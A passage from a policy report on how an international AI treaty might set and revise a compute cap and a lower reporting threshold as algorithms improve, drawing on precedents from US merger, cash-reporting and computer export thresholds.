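The extra computation also gives inspectors something to look for. Barnett suggests that if making a model dangerous in this way takes a lot of computation, only large clusters may be able to provide it, and those would already be monitored. But the MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish dangerous use from ordinary use, which is harder than distinguishing training from use. Scher argues that running a model is usually too cheap for the cost to deter a determined attacker. This may hold for a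 single cyberattack but not for a long research project.

### Is compute too poor a proxy?

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued more broadly that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. She also argued that policymakers who rely on compute thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. On this view, a limit of 10^24 FLOP never corresponded to a definite level of danger.

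Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy, but defend it as a first filter. They advise against using it alone to decide what a developer must do about the risks. Their argument supports a reporting threshold well, but it supports a cap much less strongly.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls partly answer Hooker, because they quantify one of her complaints. If the fall is steady, governments can allow for it by revising the limits. They cannot do the same for differences between developers at any one time. Scher's data show that two companies can train equally capable models within a few months of each other using very different amounts of compute. A cap low enough to stop the more efficient company will also stop the less efficient one from building a model that is probably harmless, and adjusting the gap will not prevent this.

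## What happened to other thresholds that were indexed or left alone

If better algorithms keep making a compute limit less effective, governments will have to revise it, either by a formula or by a new decision each time. The United States has tried both methods with other thresholds, and has left one unchanged for more than 50 years. These thresholds have differed a good deal in how predictable they were, how much work they created and how long they took to change.

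### Merger notification

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce competition law, before a large merger or acquisition and then to wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. Two thresholds determine which deals need a notice. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026), companies do not have to report deals worth $133.9 million or less. Between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, they have to report a deal only if both sides are big enough, which generally means sales or assets of at least $267.8 million for one and $26.8 million for the other. Above $535.5 million, they have to report a deal regardless of their size.

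In 2000, Congress amended the Act so that the FTC has to revise the thresholds every year in line with gross national product (GNP), the value of everything a country's residents produce. The two thresholds started at $50 million and $200 million, and the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) gives the current figures. The calculation is simple:

new threshold = original threshold × (latest GNP ÷ GNP in the base year)

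By 2026, the fraction had reached about 2.68. Because it multiplies both thresholds, the upper one is still four times the lower one, as it was in 2000.

The same notice contains two linked figures that follow different indexes. Companies pay a fee with each notification, and the fee is higher for bigger deals. The FTC adjusts the deal sizes at which higher fees apply by GNP, but it adjusts the fees themselves by consumer prices. By the 2026 schedule, the deal sizes had risen 17% from 2022 and the largest fee had risen 9%. If a cap and a reporting threshold followed those two indexes, the gap ratio would change by about 7% in three years without anyone deciding to change it.

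The yearly revision doesn't need a vote. The FTC announced the 2026 figures on 14 January and published them in the Federal Register on 16 January. Revised figures take effect 30 days after publication, but the thirtieth day was a Sunday and the Monday was a public holiday, so these took effect on 17 February. One article on Mondaq (2026), a website that carries law firms' notes, gave the date as 15 February. Even a rule this simple can confuse people, so it helps that the FTC also publishes the effective date.

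When a threshold changes between the signing and completion of a deal, the completion date decides which threshold applies. For example, two large companies that agreed a $130 million deal in late 2025 had to report it if they completed it before 17 February 2026, when the threshold was still $126.4 million, but not if they completed it later. Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) notes that the thresholds tend to rise every year except in recessions. In a normal year, a delay can therefore remove the duty to report but not create it. If the threshold fell, a deal that was exempt when signed could become reportable before completion.

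The index makes the thresholds easy to predict. Anyone who followed the GNP figures could have estimated the 2026 rise of 5.9% fairly well in advance. There is no comparable official statistic for algorithmic efficiency.

The effect on workload is easier to misread, because the 2000 amendment that introduced the index also raised the minimum deal size from $15 million to $50 million in one step. That multiplied the threshold by 3.3, more than all the indexing since then. We can therefore learn about the effect of higher thresholds from any fall in the number of notices soon after 2000, but little about indexing. The index stops the workload from creeping back up. It tracks GNP in current prices, which includes both inflation and real growth, so if deals grow at the same pace as the economy, the thresholds should keep catching about the same share of them.

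### Cash transaction reports

American banks, casinos and money-transfer businesses must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set that figure in 1972 to help investigators follow criminal money, and has never adjusted it for inflation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, calculates in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that an equivalent threshold in 2023 would have been $72,880. The threshold has lost 86% of its real value, which has made the rule much stricter without anyone voting for the change.

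The number of reports rose from 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. Inflation is only one possible reason. Software that is better at adding up a customer's separate transactions may also have raised the number, while new exemptions and the move from cash to cards have lowered it. GAO therefore estimated that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have produced at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014, or at most about 2 million in 2023.

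Raising the cash threshold to $20,000 would have cut the 2023 total by 65%. The number of reportable training runs seems much less sensitive to the threshold. If the number of runs above a compute reporting threshold triples each time the threshold falls by a factor of ten, doubling the threshold would remove only about 28% of them. A compute threshold that was slightly too low would therefore do less harm than the cash threshold has done, but raising it slightly would also bring less relief.

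In 2023, law enforcement agencies looked at fewer than 3% of the cash reports filed over the previous ten years. They looked at 3.4% of the reports for more than $50,000 and 2.2% of the smaller ones. The Treasury estimates that each report takes about eight minutes, which comes to 2.8 million hours a year at the 2023 volume. GAO uses the Treasury's figures to estimate a cost of about $3.40 per report, but some banks and credit unions put it at $10 to $81 because managers and compliance staff have to check the forms.

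The threshold also creates work for banks on transactions below it, because some customers split a large transaction into smaller ones to avoid a report. This is a crime, and banks that suspect it have to file a different, more detailed report. In 2023, the Treasury counted more than 500,000 of these reports.

Correcting the threshold has been slow, partly because investigators have come to rely on the extra reports. About 76% of the agencies GAO surveyed thought a higher threshold would make it harder to fight crime, and about half thought a lower one would help. Criminal investigators at the IRS, the American tax authority, searched cash reports an average of 866,178 times a year from 2023 to 2025 (IRS 2026). Investigators have a reasonable case against raising the threshold, since a report that looks useless today may match a suspect's name years later. But the same argument would support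 almost any threshold, because a lower one always gives investigators more reports to search.

The Treasury studied raising the threshold in 2004 and asked for views again in 2019, but changed nothing. Congress then ordered it to review the threshold by January 2022. In December 2024, the Treasury's financial crime office was still telling GAO that it would address the issue in its review. In May 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in testimony that the threshold was still $10,000.

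The House bill *H.R. 1799* (2025) would raise the threshold to $30,000, according to BillTrack50, and a committee has reported it to the full House. A Senate bill described in Congress.wiki's *Streamline Act* would make the same increase and then adjust the figure for inflation every five years. $30,000 is about 41% of the 1972 threshold in 2023 dollars. The five-year interval seems adequate for prices, since at 3% annual inflation the threshold would lose about 14% of its value before each adjustment.

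### High-performance computers

The closest precedent for a compute treaty is the American system of export controls on powerful computers, which for three years had a notification threshold below its licence threshold. Officials rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which measures speed rather than total computation. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a history written for Congress, starts with the 1992 rule, which required a licence for exports above 195 MTOPS. In 1996, the government sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters selling to the third tier, which included China, Russia and India, needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military and above 7,000 if the buyer was civilian. Exporters had to judge for themselves which kind of buyer they had.

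The change greatly reduced the paperwork. GAO's 1998 audit *Export Controls* reports that computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. But in 1997, exporters sent several computers without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military buyer in China. Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to anyone in a third-tier country. Officials from several departments had ten days to object in writing, and if any did, the exporter had to apply for a licence. For civilian buyers, the licence level was 3.5 times the notification level.

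GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that exporters sent 938 notices for computers in this band between February 1998 and March 1999, or about 70 a month. Officials cleared 828 after a short wait, objected to 101 (about one in nine) and returned 9 as incomplete. Of the 101 sales that then needed a licence, officials approved 16 and refused 6. They returned the other 79 applications without a decision, which in effect blocked those sales. Nine of the objections concerned buyers who had already received American computers without a licence. Some exporters avoided the system by supplying a computer below 2,000 MTOPS instead.

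The government found it harder to check what happened to the computers after export. Congress wanted officials to verify every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that went to a third-tier country. They checked 104 of the 390 exported in the first year. Almost two-thirds of the rest were in China, which had not allowed verification visits before June 1998. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the backlog had reached about 700 by January 2002 and included computers no longer advanced enough to need controlling.

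### Two levels on different timetables

The President could raise the licence level for civilian buyers at once, but could not raise the notification level until 180 days after sending Congress a report justifying the change. *Export Controls* (Johnson 2000), testimony by a GAO official, describes this arrangement, and *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of a Commerce Department report, covers the later changes. The table shows the levels for civilian buyers in third-tier countries, with each licence level up to 2000 dated from its announcement.

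| Period | Notification level (MTOPS) | Licence level (MTOPS) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1998 to July 1999 | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3.5 |
| July 1999 to January 2000 | 2,000 | 12,300 | 6.2 |
| Late January 2000 | 6,500 | 12,300 | 1.9 |
| February to August 2000 | 6,500 | 20,000 | 3.1 |
| Late August 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| From 30 August 2000 | 12,500 | 28,000 | 2.2 |
| From 20 March 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 1 |
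| From March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 1 |

The ratio went from 3.5 to 6.2, then to 1.9 and back up to 3.1, in about seven months, probably without anyone intending it. It moved because changing one level required Congress to act and changing the other did not. The merger thresholds have avoided this problem for 25 years because the same calculation changes both on the same day.

The band's disappearance was similarly accidental. Until August 2000, the notification level always matched the level at which military buyers needed a licence. The Clinton administration then stopped distinguishing between military and civilian buyers and chose a single licence level of 28,000 MTOPS. It proposed the same figure for notifications, so there would be no gap between the two levels once the waiting period ended. Senator Fred Thompson, who chaired the hearing recorded in *High Performance Computer Export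 Controls* (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, 2001), objected that the government would no longer have any record of sales below the licence level, and concluded that "we are still flying blind".

The waiting period could also make a revision almost pointless. The notification level of 28,000 finally took effect on 28 February 2001, and a level of 85,000 replaced it 20 days later. The second change came so soon because Congress had by then shortened the wait to 60 days.

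A delay in updating a threshold does more harm when the thing it measures is changing quickly. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions since 1993, which raised the export threshold almost a thousandfold in eight years, or by a factor of about 2.4 each year. At that rate, a threshold falls behind by a factor of 1.5 in 180 days and 1.15 in 60 days. The merger thresholds take 30 days to come into force, but at 5.9% a year they fall behind by only about 0.5%. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold each year, a 180-day delay would leave a compute limit too high by a factor of three.

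### Why the computer levels kept going out of date

Part of the trouble was that officials left very little headroom. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains that they set the level at 28,000 MTOPS because they expected computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months. That left a margin of 8% when the fastest mass-market processor was about to go from under 4,000 MTOPS to 6,100, and the level lasted less than a year.

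The rule applied only to single machines, so buyers could link several uncontrolled ones into a cluster. By May 1999, people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that were easy to buy. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, thought that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security", but a Defense Department analysis in 2001 concluded that a cluster was not as capable as a single high-performance computer. Even for single machines, actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

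GAO's most persistent complaint was that the government never worked out which computers were dangerous. The law, which Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* reproduces, required the President to justify each new notification level by examining whether other countries could supply such computers, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. The reports dealt mainly with availability, and in practice the levels followed the market. The August 2000 report covered 22 military uses, although an earlier government-sponsored study had identified 172 that ran on computers up to the new level. Johnson told senators that officials had justified an earlier increase by calling the computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", but that neither term was defined in law or regulation. GAO therefore could not test the claim.

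Relying on the market also meant relying on forecasts from the industry that sold the computers. In January 2002, President Bush raised the level from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS after a computer industry group asked for a change. Industry representatives had told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available early that year. GAO contacted the ten companies that the President's report named as makers of these servers and found that only Unisys was producing them. An index based on past sales would have avoided this mistake, though it would always have lagged somewhat behind the market.

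The 2002 increase also caused diplomatic difficulties. The United States raised the level without waiting for agreement from the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate their controls on goods with military uses. State Department officials said this might make it harder to reach agreement on other controls. A compute treaty would be more vulnerable to a unilateral change, since its limits only work if every party applies the same ones.

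Frequent changes were hard on exporters too. In fiscal year 2001, the Commerce Department approved 32 licences to export computers and refused one, but it returned another 39 applications without action, usually because the exporter hadn't needed a licence. Those 39 were more than half of the applications, which suggests that many companies had lost track of the rules.

Leaving the levels alone would still have been worse. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, three to six times the original notification level. Without the revisions, exporters would have had to notify the government about almost every new desktop they sold to China or Russia, and officials looking for weapons laboratories would have had to search through those notices.

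The licence level stayed the same for four years after January 2002. In February 2006, the President changed both the level and the unit, replacing MTOPS with "weighted teraflops", which measure how fast a computer does arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report to Congress again did not cover everything the law required. The new unit is now outdated too, because it does not count the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that developers mostly use to train AI models. An index can keep a threshold's number up to date, but someone also has to check periodically that the unit still measures the right thing.

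## Whether to index the cap, the reporting threshold or both

US merger thresholds rise with the economy so that they keep covering about the same share of deals. A compute limit that represents a fixed level of capability has to fall, because developers need less compute each year to reach that level. If algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP has to drop to 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two to exclude the same models. But there are also reasons to raise compute limits, and they apply more to the reporting threshold than to the cap.

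### Which way each limit should move

Heim and Koessler see more efficient algorithms as a reason both to lower a threshold and to raise it. The reason to lower it is that a smaller run can produce an equally risky model. But more startups and academics can then train capable models, so lowering the threshold as algorithms improve will burden developers with little money and give regulators more developers to oversee. Cheaper chips also add to regulators' workload, because more people can afford a run of 10^24 FLOP, but they don't make that run more dangerous. Regulators who raise a threshold to reduce their workload accept more risk.

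Regulators may also learn that models they worried about are harmless, or society may get better at withstanding misuse. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the efficiency gain as the fastest rate at which a threshold might have to fall. For example, if algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, and better defences let governments tolerate models equivalent to 1.5 times as much compute each year, the threshold needs to halve each year (3 ÷ 1.5 = 2).

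A treaty with two limits can treat these pressures separately. Nobody files a report on a forbidden run, so the reporting burden is no reason to raise the cap. The cap should fall as efficiency improves, but somewhat more slowly to allow for better defences. Scher and colleagues would presumably keep that allowance small. They expect AI to produce at least one technology that makes attack cheap and defence infeasible, and they warn that attackers may get capable AI before defenders have finished securing their systems. Nobody can measure how much safer a society has become in a year, so it would be better for governments to decide to raise the cap when they have evidence that defences have improved than to build an assumption about defences into a formula.

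### Five possible schedules

The table compares five schedules that start with a reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP and a cap of 10^24 FLOP, assuming algorithms improve 3× a year. The last column shows how much compute a model trained at the new cap would have needed when the treaty began. A figure of 10^24 means the cap still excludes the same models.

| Schedule | Reporting threshold after 3 years | Cap after 3 years | Gap ratio | Run at the cap, in original compute |
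|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither moves | 10^22 | 10^24 | 100 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Only the cap falls | 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 3.7 | 10^24 |
| Both fall together | 3.7 × 10^20 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 100 | 10^24 |
| Both fall, but reporting stops at 10^21 | 10^21 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 37 | 10^24 |
| Both follow the largest run, if it grows 4× a year | 6.4 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 100 | 1.7 × 10^27 |

Keeping both limits fixed is the simplest rule for developers, and it is adequate if the treaty's research ban slows progress enough. If the ban held progress to 1.2× a year, a training run at the cap after three years would achieve only as much as a run 1.7 times that size would have at the start. At 3× a year, the multiple would be 27.

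Lowering only the cap preserves its meaning without requiring more small developers to report, but it narrows the gap. The ratio of the cap to the reporting threshold falls from 100 to 33 after one year, 11 after two and 3.7 after three, and the two limits meet after 4.2 years. Since the ratio must be at least 3 to 10 to allow for honest counting errors, the arrangement becomes unreliable after two to three years. The cap on post-training starts at only 10^23 FLOP, so it reaches the reporting threshold after 2.1 years. From then on, a developer could break that cap with a run too small to report, and the treaty would have to lower the reporting threshold anyway. If algorithms improved 10× a year, the main cap would reach the reporting threshold after two years and the post-training cap after one.

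If both limits fall together, the cap stays at 100 times the reporting threshold, but ordinary users soon have to report. After three years, 16 H100s would pass the threshold in about 6.5 hours, compared with a week at the start, and a single H100 would pass it in just over four days. If a run at the original cap costs $1 million, as MIRI estimates, a run at the lowered threshold would cost about $370. A university team in Singapore trained the small model TinyLlama on 16 chips, using more than half the compute that the cap would then allow. If the number of runs triples with each tenfold drop in size, inspectors would receive about 1,400 reports a year instead of 295.

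At 10× a year, this schedule would make the limits absurdly low after three years, with the reporting threshold at 10^19 FLOP and the cap at 10^21. Sixteen H100s would pass the reporting threshold in under 11 minutes, and TinyLlama's training compute would be 20 times the cap.

Any schedule that lowers the cap also has to lower the limit on unmonitored chips. Otherwise, 16 H100s, which need two years to reach the original cap, would reach the three-year cap of 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP in 27 days.

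### Stopping at a floor

A floor under the reporting threshold would spare most ordinary users. With a floor of 10^21 FLOP, both limits would fall together for 2.1 years, and then the cap would continue alone. A run at the floor would cost about $1,000 and take a single H100 nearly 12 days, so few people would cross it by accident. If F is the floor, the cap reaches it after:

t = ln(K / F) / ln a

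That is 6.3 years at 3× a year and three years at 10×. At the slower rate, the gap would still be a factor of 10 after 4.2 years and a factor of 3 after 5.3 years. The floor therefore gives the treaty about two more years than lowering the cap alone would, but inspectors have to handle about three times as many reports by the time the threshold reaches the floor.

The right reporting threshold depends on how much compute people can afford, so it should rise as hardware gets cheaper. If the price of compute halved every two years, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^21 FLOP after two years and 4 × 10^21 after four. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would restrict the development of better chips, which would slow the fall in price.

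Unreported runs below the floor keep improving. Barnett expects that compute-based rules would probably become infeasible once a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A gaming card a fifth as fast as an H100 would do about 6 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, ignoring its smaller memory. If training efficiency improves 3× a year, one such card running for a year could match a run at the original cap 4.6 years into the treaty. At 10× a year, it could do so after 2.2 years. Only slower research can prevent this, wherever the floor is set.

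Even so, a treaty would work better with a floor than with both limits falling indefinitely. Once the reporting threshold fell low enough to cover people training models on a few chips, inspectors could not review most of the reports, and many of those people would not know the rule applied to them.

### Following the largest run

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a report for the European Commission's research service published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, consider a threshold that moves automatically, for example by staying a factor of ten below the largest known training run. This works well for reporting because, as Kumar and Manning forecast, the number of reports stays fairly steady. It would also suit the European AI Act, which defines the capabilities of concern as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced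 models. Heim and Koessler read this as a standard that changes as those models improve, so the Act's threshold would have to rise with them.

A cap cannot work if it is indexed to the largest training run so far, because nobody could legally exceed that record. The largest run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and MIRI's cap is a 500th of that, or 10^24 FLOP. If the treaty fixed the cap at that fraction, it would stay at 10^24 FLOP until someone violated the treaty. A secret run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would raise the cap tenfold for everyone, unless the treaty excluded illegal runs from the calculation.

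Counting only the past year's runs when setting the cap doesn't help. A cap set at half the largest of those runs would fall by at least half every year, whether or not algorithms had improved, and one set at twice the largest would double every year as long as somebody trained right up to it.

Even for reporting, this kind of threshold has drawbacks. Erben and colleagues warn that developers would find it hard to plan and that leading companies could influence the level by choosing what to disclose. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest run, for example, a company that announced a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would raise it from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 and so exempt its smaller models from the rules. Such a threshold may also fail to account for improvements that let a developer reach the same capability with less compute.

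### What an index should measure

Without an official statistic to follow, a treaty could write an assumed rate of algorithmic progress, a, into its text:

cap after t years = K / a^t

If the assumed annual rate is a and the true rate is b, the cap is wrong by a factor of (b/a)^t after t years. With an assumed rate of 3× and a true rate of 10×, it would be 3.3 times too high after one year, 11 times after two and 37 times after three. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP would then be 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP when it should be 10^21. If the two rates were swapped, the cap would be 37 times too low after three years and would forbid a lot of harmless work.

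The error grows because the formula compounds a guess. The merger index avoids this by comparing two measured levels of national output, and a compute index could do the same:

new cap = original cap × (compute needed now ÷ compute needed at the start)

The cap can be indexed by multiplying its original value by a fraction, which is the compute now needed to reach a fixed test score divided by the compute needed when the treaty began. Suppose the original cap was 10^24 FLOP, and the best available methods needed 10^22 FLOP to reach that score when the treaty began and 2.5 × 10^21 a year later. The fraction is 0.25, so the cap falls to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the second measurement were wrong by a factor of two, the cap would be too. The error would not carry over to the next year, because each year's cap is calculated from the original cap and a new measurement.

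Inspectors could find the figure by training models of several sizes with the newest methods they knew, then estimating the smallest training run that would reach the score. They would have to keep the test questions secret so that nobody could train on them. They would also need several overlapping tests, because each test becomes less useful over time.

Tests on models of this size may underestimate progress near the cap, because some methods help more in larger runs. Inspectors would also miss any method that a developer had kept secret. Both errors make progress look slower than it is and leave the cap too high, so a cautious treaty would lower the cap somewhat further than the measured progress would require.

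The review interval depends on how wrong the assumed rate of algorithmic improvement might be. If the treaty assumes 3× a year and the true rate is 10×, the cap will be off by a factor of two after seven months and a factor of three after 11. Heim and Koessler recommend checking a threshold at least every couple of months. That makes sense for spotting a sudden advance, but it is too frequent for revising a formula. At 3× a year, algorithms improve by only 1.2× in two months, so if each measurement could be wrong by a factor of two, most of the revisions would reflect noise. Revising the formula every six or 12 months would follow the trend better.

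Erben and colleagues add that a threshold should hold until the next review. They suggest allowing for a doubling over six months if the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year. A falling cap should likewise be set low enough to last until its next revision. If inspectors revise it once a year and expect a 3× gain, they should set it at a third of the measured level on the first day. Developers lose some room early in the year, but the cap does not become too high unless progress is faster than forecast.

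### Who compiles the index

The inspectorate would have the best data, because it would see the code and training data behind every declared run. Outside researchers such as Epoch AI know less, but anyone can check their figures, while most of the inspectorate's data would be secret.

The choice of method can affect the indexed cap as much as the data. After a year, using MIRI's median estimate of 16× would lower the cap to 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, while using its weighted average of 60×, from the same models, would lower it to 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The parties should therefore agree on the exact calculation before they know the result.

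Developers would generally want the index to understate progress, because that would keep the cap higher. They could submit models that deliberately did badly on the tests, or leave their best methods out of declared runs. Basing the index on the most efficient model inspectors could find would limit this, since one good model would reveal the progress whatever other developers did. The index would still not reflect a method that only one company knew and kept secret.

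Governments also have a stake in the index, since a country with better algorithms than its rival would gain if the index missed them. One safeguard would be for an American team and a Chinese team to train the same series of models separately and compare their estimates of the compute needed. If the estimates differed by more than a factor of two, the teams could repeat the work together. Otherwise, the treaty could use the lower estimate. Either side could then lower the cap slightly by reporting a low estimate, but it would have to show the other side a model that justified it.

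### Changing the limits by decision

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no index. Its inspectorate can make emergency changes, but they lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve them, so a developer who wanted to train at the old cap could wait a month. The draft also gives each country a veto over the inspectorate's decisions, but does not say whether either could use it during the 30 days. If they could, an emergency change might last only a few hours.

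A deadlock therefore restores the old cap, which becomes more permissive as algorithms improve. With an index, the cap would instead keep falling unless both countries agreed to stop it, so the government that wanted a higher limit would have to persuade the other. But an index that overstates progress could also become hard to correct. The treaty could guard against this by requiring a new vote once the formula has lowered the cap by a factor of ten in total, which would take about two years at 3× a year.

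The draft contains two ways to tighten the rules without changing any number. Either country can veto declared runs that it thinks have become too dangerous. If the inspectorate sees worrying capabilities, it can also pause a whole class of runs, such as all those above 3 × 10^23 FLOP that use a particular method. These powers make a deadlock less serious for declared runs, but they do nothing about runs below the reporting threshold.

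The European Commission can change the EU AI Act's thresholds by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. If algorithms improve 10× a year, a limit falls behind by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six.

The Commission has so far been slow to use this power. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from February listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online copy of the law, still gave the threshold as 10^25 FLOP in its 27 July 2026 version. By then, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, had changed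 other parts of the Act. The law requires the Commission to update the thresholds "when necessary" but sets no date. If the threshold had grown 4× a year since the end of 2023, in line with the largest training run, it would have reached about 3 × 10^26 FLOP by mid-2026.

California's SB 53, which imposes transparency duties on developers of the largest models, does set a date for reviewing its threshold but gives officials less power to change it. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* says the department must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update this definition. An earlier version of the bill let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. A California Assembly committee analysis records that lawmakers replaced that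 power with the yearly recommendations, so any change needs a new law. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, lists no filing yet.

SB 53 also gives the department criteria that would suit a treaty. Developers should be able to tell before training whether the rules apply to them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check it. A cap that follows a published formula meets these criteria better than one that depends on a competitor's latest training run or a committee's next decision.

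Erben and colleagues nevertheless lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. They argue that its staff would build expertise and could respond quickly to a breakthrough, though developers would face more uncertainty. This is good advice for a single regulator, but a treaty body answers to rival governments, and its experts can do little if either government blocks them. It would be safer to adjust the cap by formula for steady progress and have the experts deal with sudden advances and mistakes in the formula. Both governments should have to agree before the cap is raised.

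### Runs already under way

When a limit falls, a run that was legal when it started will sometimes exceed the new limit before it finishes. Suppose a developer with 100 H100s begins a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which should take 94 days. On day 30, the cap falls from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23. The run has used about 2.6 × 10^23 by then and will pass the new cap on day 39.

The merger rules would go by the completion date, so this developer would have to stop on day 39. The unfinished model would still exist, but it would probably be worse than one planned for the smaller budget from the start. If the treaty went by the start date instead, developers would rush to start runs just before each reduction. Some might start on a few chips to claim the old cap and move to a larger cluster later, and others might never end their runs. Erben and colleagues note that companies may be moving towards continuous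 training, in which they keep updating a model and no run has a clear end.

A start-date rule with a deadline would avoid most of these problems. An approved run could keep the old cap if it stayed within its declared FLOP and finished within, say, 60 days of the change. Erben and colleagues note that the largest training runs take two to six months, and they want regulators to publish likely future thresholds so that developers can plan around them. Runs under MIRI's cap are much shorter, since a developer with 200 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in under 60 days. The delay would also add little risk. Even if algorithms improved 10× a year, they would improve only about 1.5× in 60 days.

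Smaller, more frequent cuts would reduce the rush. If progress is 3× a year, a single annual revision cuts the cap by 67%, while quarterly revisions cut it by 24% each time. Inspectors could measure progress once a year and publish the next four quarterly caps together. Monthly cuts of 9% would be smoother still, but the history of American limits on computer exports suggests that companies lose track of limits that change too often.

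Emergency reductions need a stricter rule. If inspectors lower the cap because they have discovered a dangerous method, existing runs should not continue for another 60 days. Developers can save a checkpoint and pause, losing time but not the work already done.

Lowering the reporting threshold causes a different problem for runs already under way. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires governments to halt undeclared runs. Read literally, if the threshold fell from 10^22 to 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, governments would have to stop every undeclared run already between those two figures, although the developers had done nothing wrong. The treaty should give these developers a couple of weeks to file a declaration, and let the runs continue while inspectors review the declarations.

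Models trained before a revision also need a rule. Erben and colleagues warn that lowering a threshold can bring in large numbers of older models. A treaty has little reason to recall a model trained legally under an earlier cap, because if the index is accurate, the new cap allows models that are just as capable. Further training is more concerning, because a developer could apply newer methods to a model that is already larger than anyone could now legally train. Scher and colleagues apply a lower post-training cap to models that predate their agreement. The treaty could extend that cap to any model trained before the latest revision. It should also add up all of a model's later training, as SB 53 does, so that a developer cannot avoid the limit with a series of small runs.

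## Choosing a width: a worked example

The drafter of a treaty first chooses the cap, then the counting rules, the time between revisions and the allowance for undercounting, and then estimates how fast algorithms will improve. The drafter can use a short formula to calculate the smallest adequate gap from these inputs, and then check whether inspectors could handle the reports that gap would produce. If they couldn't, the treaty can ask for less in each report or revise its limits more often, and the drafter repeats the calculation until both the gap and the workload are acceptable.

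### The smallest adequate gap

Suppose governments set a cap of K and will next revise it in T years. A model that needs K FLOP today will need only K/a^T by then, where a is the yearly efficiency gain. The developer may also undercount. Let e be the largest likely undercount, meaning the true total divided by the developer's figure. The estimate could then be as low as K/(e × a^T), and the developer will still declare the run if that is no lower than the reporting threshold, K/g:

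K / (e × a^T) ≥ K / g

g ≥ e × a^T

This calculation is original to this report. It ensures that an honest developer still has to report a run that matches what the cap originally allowed, even on the last day before a revision.

| Largest undercount (e) | Gain per year (a) | Smallest gap, revised yearly | Smallest gap, revised every 2 years | A gap of 100 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3× | 4 | 12 | 4.0 years |
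| 1.3 | 10× | 13 | 130 | 1.9 years |
| 1.3 | 60× | 78 | 4,700 | 1.1 years |
| 3 | 3× | 9 | 27 | 3.2 years |
| 3 | 10× | 30 | 300 | 1.5 years |
| 3 | 60× | 180 | 10,800 | 10 months |

Counting compute more accurately narrows the gap by a factor of 2.3 at most, whatever the rate of progress. Revising every year instead of every two narrows it by a factor of a, the yearly rate of progress, so when a is 10 or 60, annual revision narrows the gap much more than better counting does.

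T has to include the delay between measuring progress and changing the limits. If inspectors measure progress each January but the new limits take effect in April, each set of limits has to last until 15 months after the measurement it was based on. With progress of 10× a year and an undercount of 1.3×, the smallest gap is then 23×, compared with 13× if T were 12 months.

The formula also assumes that each revision restores the gap. If the reporting threshold has a floor of 10^21 FLOP, the gap narrows as the cap falls from 10^24. At 3× a year, with an undercount of 1.3, the fifth yearly revision would leave a gap of 4.1, which is just enough, and the sixth would leave 1.4. At 10×, the second revision would leave a gap of 10 when the formula requires 13. From then on, governments would have to revise the limits more often or lower the floor.

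### Making the choices

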